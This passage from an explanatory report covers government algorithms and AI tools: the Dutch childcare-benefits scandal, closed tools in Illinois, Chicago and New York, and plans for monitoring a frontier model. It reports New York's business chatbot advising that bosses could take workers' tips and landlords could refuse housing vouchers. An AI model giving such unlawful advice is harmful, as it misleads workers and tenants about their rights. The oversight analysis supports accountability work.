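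| July 2020 | Dutch Data Protection Authority | The office had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way | A fine of €2.75 million in December 2021 |
| December 2020 | Parliamentary committee | The state had violated basic principles of the rule of law | The government resigned in January 2021 |

The data protection authority also found that in 2018 the office still had the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens on record, although it should have deleted that data in 2014. In 2022 the authority fined the tax administration another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of about 270,000 people whom staff had linked to possible fraud.

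The parliamentary committee blamed Parliament for passing a law with too little room for hardship, ministers for giving Parliament incomplete information, and judges for upholding the harsh reading of the law for years. The court rulings help explain why the warnings failed, since an official could cite them as proof that the parents were wrong. Palmen's memo also went to the managers whose conduct it criticised. After a 2013 scandal in which criminals from Bulgaria exploited Dutch benefits, politicians wanted more fraud checks.

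### Harm from the model and harm from the law

The wrongful demands began eight years before the model came into use, so the model can't have caused all of them. The published totals don't separate the parents the model selected from those whom fraud teams chose. But a simple calculation shows how the model and the rule interacted.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 parents, 500 have a gap in their receipts like the one above. The office has time to check 500 files. If it picks them at random, it will find about 25 of the gaps. If it uses a model that is four times better at finding them, it will find about 100.

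| How the office picks files | Gaps found | Total demanded, all-or-nothing | Total demanded, in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 25 | €300,000 | €6,925 |
| With the model | 100 | €1,200,000 | €27,700 |

A more accurate model does more damage under a harsh rule. An auditor who tested only the model's accuracy would have counted those extra 75 families as a success.

The model itself did harm mostly by affecting who received the demands. If two parents had lost the same receipt, the one without Dutch citizenship was more likely to face a check. That would have been wrong even if every bill had been €277. The Council of State's ruling corrected the size of the demands but not this discrimination. Removing nationality from the model in 2018 had left the all-or-nothing rule in force for another year. An overseer therefore has to review both how the tool chooses people and what happens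 to them after they are flagged.

### The cost of repair

In March 2020 the Dutch government set aside €500 million for compensation. The budget is now heading towards €12 billion, and thousands of objections are still undecided, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The minister in charge is Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo.

About 70,000 parents have applied, and the government has recognised more than 40,000 as victims. It promised each of them at least €30,000 after a fairly light check, because they had already waited so long. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports findings by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of these parents were not victims, an estimate from seven people closely involved in the assessments. At €30,000 each, that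 comes to at least €600 million, which the government won't ask them to repay. NRC also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for the real victims.

By the end of 2025 officials had finished nearly all the basic assessments, according to the government's progress report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim more by entering their losses on a government website, where they may get an offer within a month, or by telling their story to a foundation, SGH, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose the foundation, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The ministry had hoped more would use the website, but people whom a government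 office has falsely accused of fraud may not want to fill in another government form.

The foundation settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675 a month for every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Those figures imply a backlog of roughly 10,000 claims, which would take until mid-2029 to clear at the current pace. Compensation costs may also grow, because a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children in a ruling published on 25 November 2026. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling in their parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

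Much of this work is finding out, years later, whom the office wronged. An agency that uses a frontier model could do this far more easily with the logs it keeps for appeals. If a version of the model turns out to omit grandparents, the invented county could list every affected family in a day and reread their files without waiting for parents to complain.

### Three tools that officials shut down

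Illinois's child welfare agency paid $366,000 for software that predicted which children would die or suffer serious injury within two years. The Chicago Tribune reported in December 2017 that the software had given more than 4,100 children a probability of 90 percent or higher, and 369 of them a probability of 100 percent. If those figures had been right, at least 3,690 children would have been killed or badly hurt. Abuse and neglect killed roughly 70 to 100 children a year in Illinois at the time. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, but the forecast was still hard to believe. The alerts overwhelmed caseworkers, and the software gave no clear warning about some children who died. Beverly Walker, the agency's new director, ended the contract because the software "didn't seem to be predicting much".

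Chicago's police department scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. In August 2016 researchers at RAND, a research institute, published a study of an early version that had listed 426 people. Being on the list did not detectably change a person's chance of becoming a victim of gun violence, but it made them more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police replied that they had since improved the model. They kept using later versions until November 2019, when the programme's federal funding was running out. In January 2020 the city's inspector general published a review that criticised unreliable scores, poor training and the use of arrests that had not led to convictions.

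New York City launched its business chatbot in September 2023. Reporters tested it in early 2024 and found that it gave unlawful advice (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). It approved of bosses taking their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. The city left it online (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot*, 2024) and added a warning that users should not treat its answers as legal advice (THE CITY, 2024). A year later, officials extended the chatbot from business rules to city services in general.

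City auditors tested the chatbot again for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). It refused to answer a question about business rubbish collection, then answered in detail when they repeated the question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change its reply. The technology office responded that over 95 percent of answers were accurate. It also said that only about 2.25 percent drew negative feedback, while the auditors put negative feedback at 71 percent.

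Both feedback figures probably come from mostly the same complaints. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. Those 50 are 71 percent of the rated answers but only about 2.3 percent of all questions. The office counts everyone who didn't click a button as satisfied, while the auditors count only people who felt strongly enough to click. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong. The auditors also recalculated the office's August accuracy figures using every question asked and got 84.8 to 92.7 percent.

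The office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one for structured testing to find the chatbot's flaws. The chatbot was gone five weeks after the audit appeared, but the audit may not have been the reason. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had singled out the chatbot while looking for savings, and The Markup reports that a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' articles and suggested cutting it.

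| Tool | First public evidence of failure | Trigger for closure | Time to closure | Who had power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois death prediction | Unclear; deaths in 2017 drew attention to it | A new director's review | Under three years from purchase | The agency's director |
| Chicago gun violence list | August 2016 | Funding running out, amid growing criticism | Three years and three months | The police leadership, the mayor and, through the budget, the council |
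| New York chatbot | March 2024 | A new mayor's search for savings | Twenty-two months | The mayor |

In Illinois and New York, the person who closed the tool had not been in charge when the agency bought it. People who have publicly championed a product find it harder to admit that it has failed. In Amsterdam, the official who had overseen Smart Check was still in charge when the city shelved it, but the city had collected figures that were hard to dispute. An agency can make failure somewhat easier to admit by deciding before launch which results will stop the tool.

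### What to monitor in a frontier model

Illinois's software and Chicago's list were poor from the start. A frontier model can also pass a demanding test in March and fail it in June because the vendor has replaced the model. The invented county would need five kinds of monitoring.

**Model versions.** The county should ask its vendor for a fixed version, rather than a product name that always points to the newest one. It should rerun all 300 past cases on each replacement, and 20 or 30 of them every week in case something has changed without notice. Each version has a retirement date, and the county needs the replacement's test results months before then, because if the replacement fails, the county will have no model once the old version is retired.

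Software can compare the model's standing instructions with the last approved text every morning and alert a named official if even one character differs. This check would have caught the manager who told the model to put concerns about supervision first.

**Samples of the logs.** Each week a reviewer picks 20 of the county's roughly 190 new histories at random and checks them against the complete files. Suppose the model normally leaves an essential fact out of 2 percent of histories, and the county will stop using it if the reviewer finds five or more such omissions in four weeks. With 80 histories checked, chance alone would trigger that rule in about 2 percent of four-week periods, or once every three or four years. If an update raised the omission rate to 8 percent, the reviewer would find enough omissions to trigger the rule within four weeks about 78 percent of the time.

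In those four weeks, though, the model would have written about 60 faulty histories. Testing the update on 300 past cases would have revealed the problem without affecting anyone, because about 24 would have failed instead of the usual six. Sampling is meant to catch what tests miss, and at three hours a file it would need nearly two full-time staff.

**Incident reports.** Screeners, investigators and parents need a simple way to report a bad output, and one person has to read all the reports together. Allegheny's staff worked around wrong scores for well over a year without anyone tracing the fault. Serious reports should also go to someone outside the department that runs the model, as Palmen's memo should have. The county should decide how to calculate its error rate before the first report arrives, or it may end up arguing over figures as far apart as 71 and 2.25 percent.

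Screeners should handle all referrals without the model for one day every few months, so that the county learns whether it has enough staff to work without it. If each referral takes 45 minutes longer, 27 referrals will need about 20 extra hours of work. A manager who knows that switching off the model would halt the hotline will find reasons to leave it on.

### Who can make an agency stop

The official responsible for AI inside an agency can act fastest. US agencies must stop any high-impact use of AI that lacks the safeguards in memo M-25-21. Around the April 2026 deadline, the State Department and Veterans Affairs retired or pulled back five such uses between them. No other kind of overseer described here is known to have stopped as many uses so quickly. But the agencies reported these results themselves, and a chief AI officer can also waive the rules and works for the people who wanted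 the tool, as Palmen did.

Inspectors general have more independence. Chicago's inspector general published its findings after the police had ended the list, so its review may have added pressure but can't be credited with the closure. The Small Business Administration's inspector general exposed an unlisted fraud pilot and obtained promises of better procedures, but had no power to shut the pilot down.

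National audit offices can compare many agencies at once. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements. Like the New York comptroller, it could recommend changes but not impose them. Its reports can still have a large effect if a legislature is willing to cut off funding.

Outside auditors and researchers have produced some of the best evidence about these tools but have the least power to act on it. Chicago's police kept scoring people for three years after RAND's study, and Allegheny County kept using its tool after the ACLU's audit. A contract can change this by requiring that a model be suspended automatically when it fails an outside test.

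Courts and data protection authorities can order a system stopped, but they often act late. A court in The Hague struck down SyRI's legal basis, and in 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions that led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks.

The invented county's council could require the model to stop if it breaches a published limit, and allow a restart only by council vote. The county's AI officer could pause the model within the hour, and an auditor who answers to the council would check the figures. Managers would then have to justify continuing in public, whereas in New York the critics had to make the case for stopping.

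### Audits under the White House accord

Overseers may soon hear that independent auditors have already checked the model their agency uses. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

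- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results

The companies have agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place a month later. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by 31 January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

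The accord covers deployed models, but the auditor examines the developer's controls, not how an agency uses the model. The auditor won't look at the county's standing instructions, the records it sends or whether its screeners catch mistakes. A model could pass every check for hacking and biological risks and still leave a grandmother out of a family history. Microsoft, whose cloud platform New York used to build its chatbot, hasn't signed the accord.

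The audits could still help indirectly. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. A county could read such a report for signs that a new version behaves unpredictably, which it could never discover from outside. The county should also ask who wrote the report and what it left out. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what counts as independence. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these questions open. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than people. Krywko also reports,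 in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Stopping too early

Withdrawing a risk score because of a false alarm can also harm people. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, fewer children went into hospital with injuries when child protection teams could see their scores. An agency that withdrew such a score after one critical news story might lose some of that protection, and nobody could identify the children who got hurt as a result. After Amsterdam closed Smart Check, applicants went back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased.

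The invented county can estimate how pausing the model would affect families. It receives about 770 referrals in four weeks. If screeners working without the model miss an essential fact in 5 percent of them, about 38 families would have incomplete histories. If the model omits a fact from 2 percent of histories and screeners catch 40 percent of those omissions, about nine families would. A needless four-week pause would therefore leave about 29 more families with incomplete histories. If the model's omission rate rose to 8 percent, about 37 families would have incomplete histories with it running, almost the same as without it.

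On these figures, the county should switch the model off when its omission rate reaches about 8 percent, but the threshold depends on how well its screeners do alone. If they miss essential facts in 15 percent of files, a model with an 8 percent omission rate is still an improvement. Whatever the average omission rate, the county should stop a model that fails one group of families much more often than others, and it must stop any unlawful use.

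The county can often stop only part of the system. It might return to the previous version, or turn off the histories only for families with very long files and have screeners handle those by hand. A full pause should have a review date, so that it doesn't become permanent because nobody wants the blame for restarting. During the pause, the county should keep checking a sample of the screeners' own work against the complete files so that it can tell whether switching off the model has helped.
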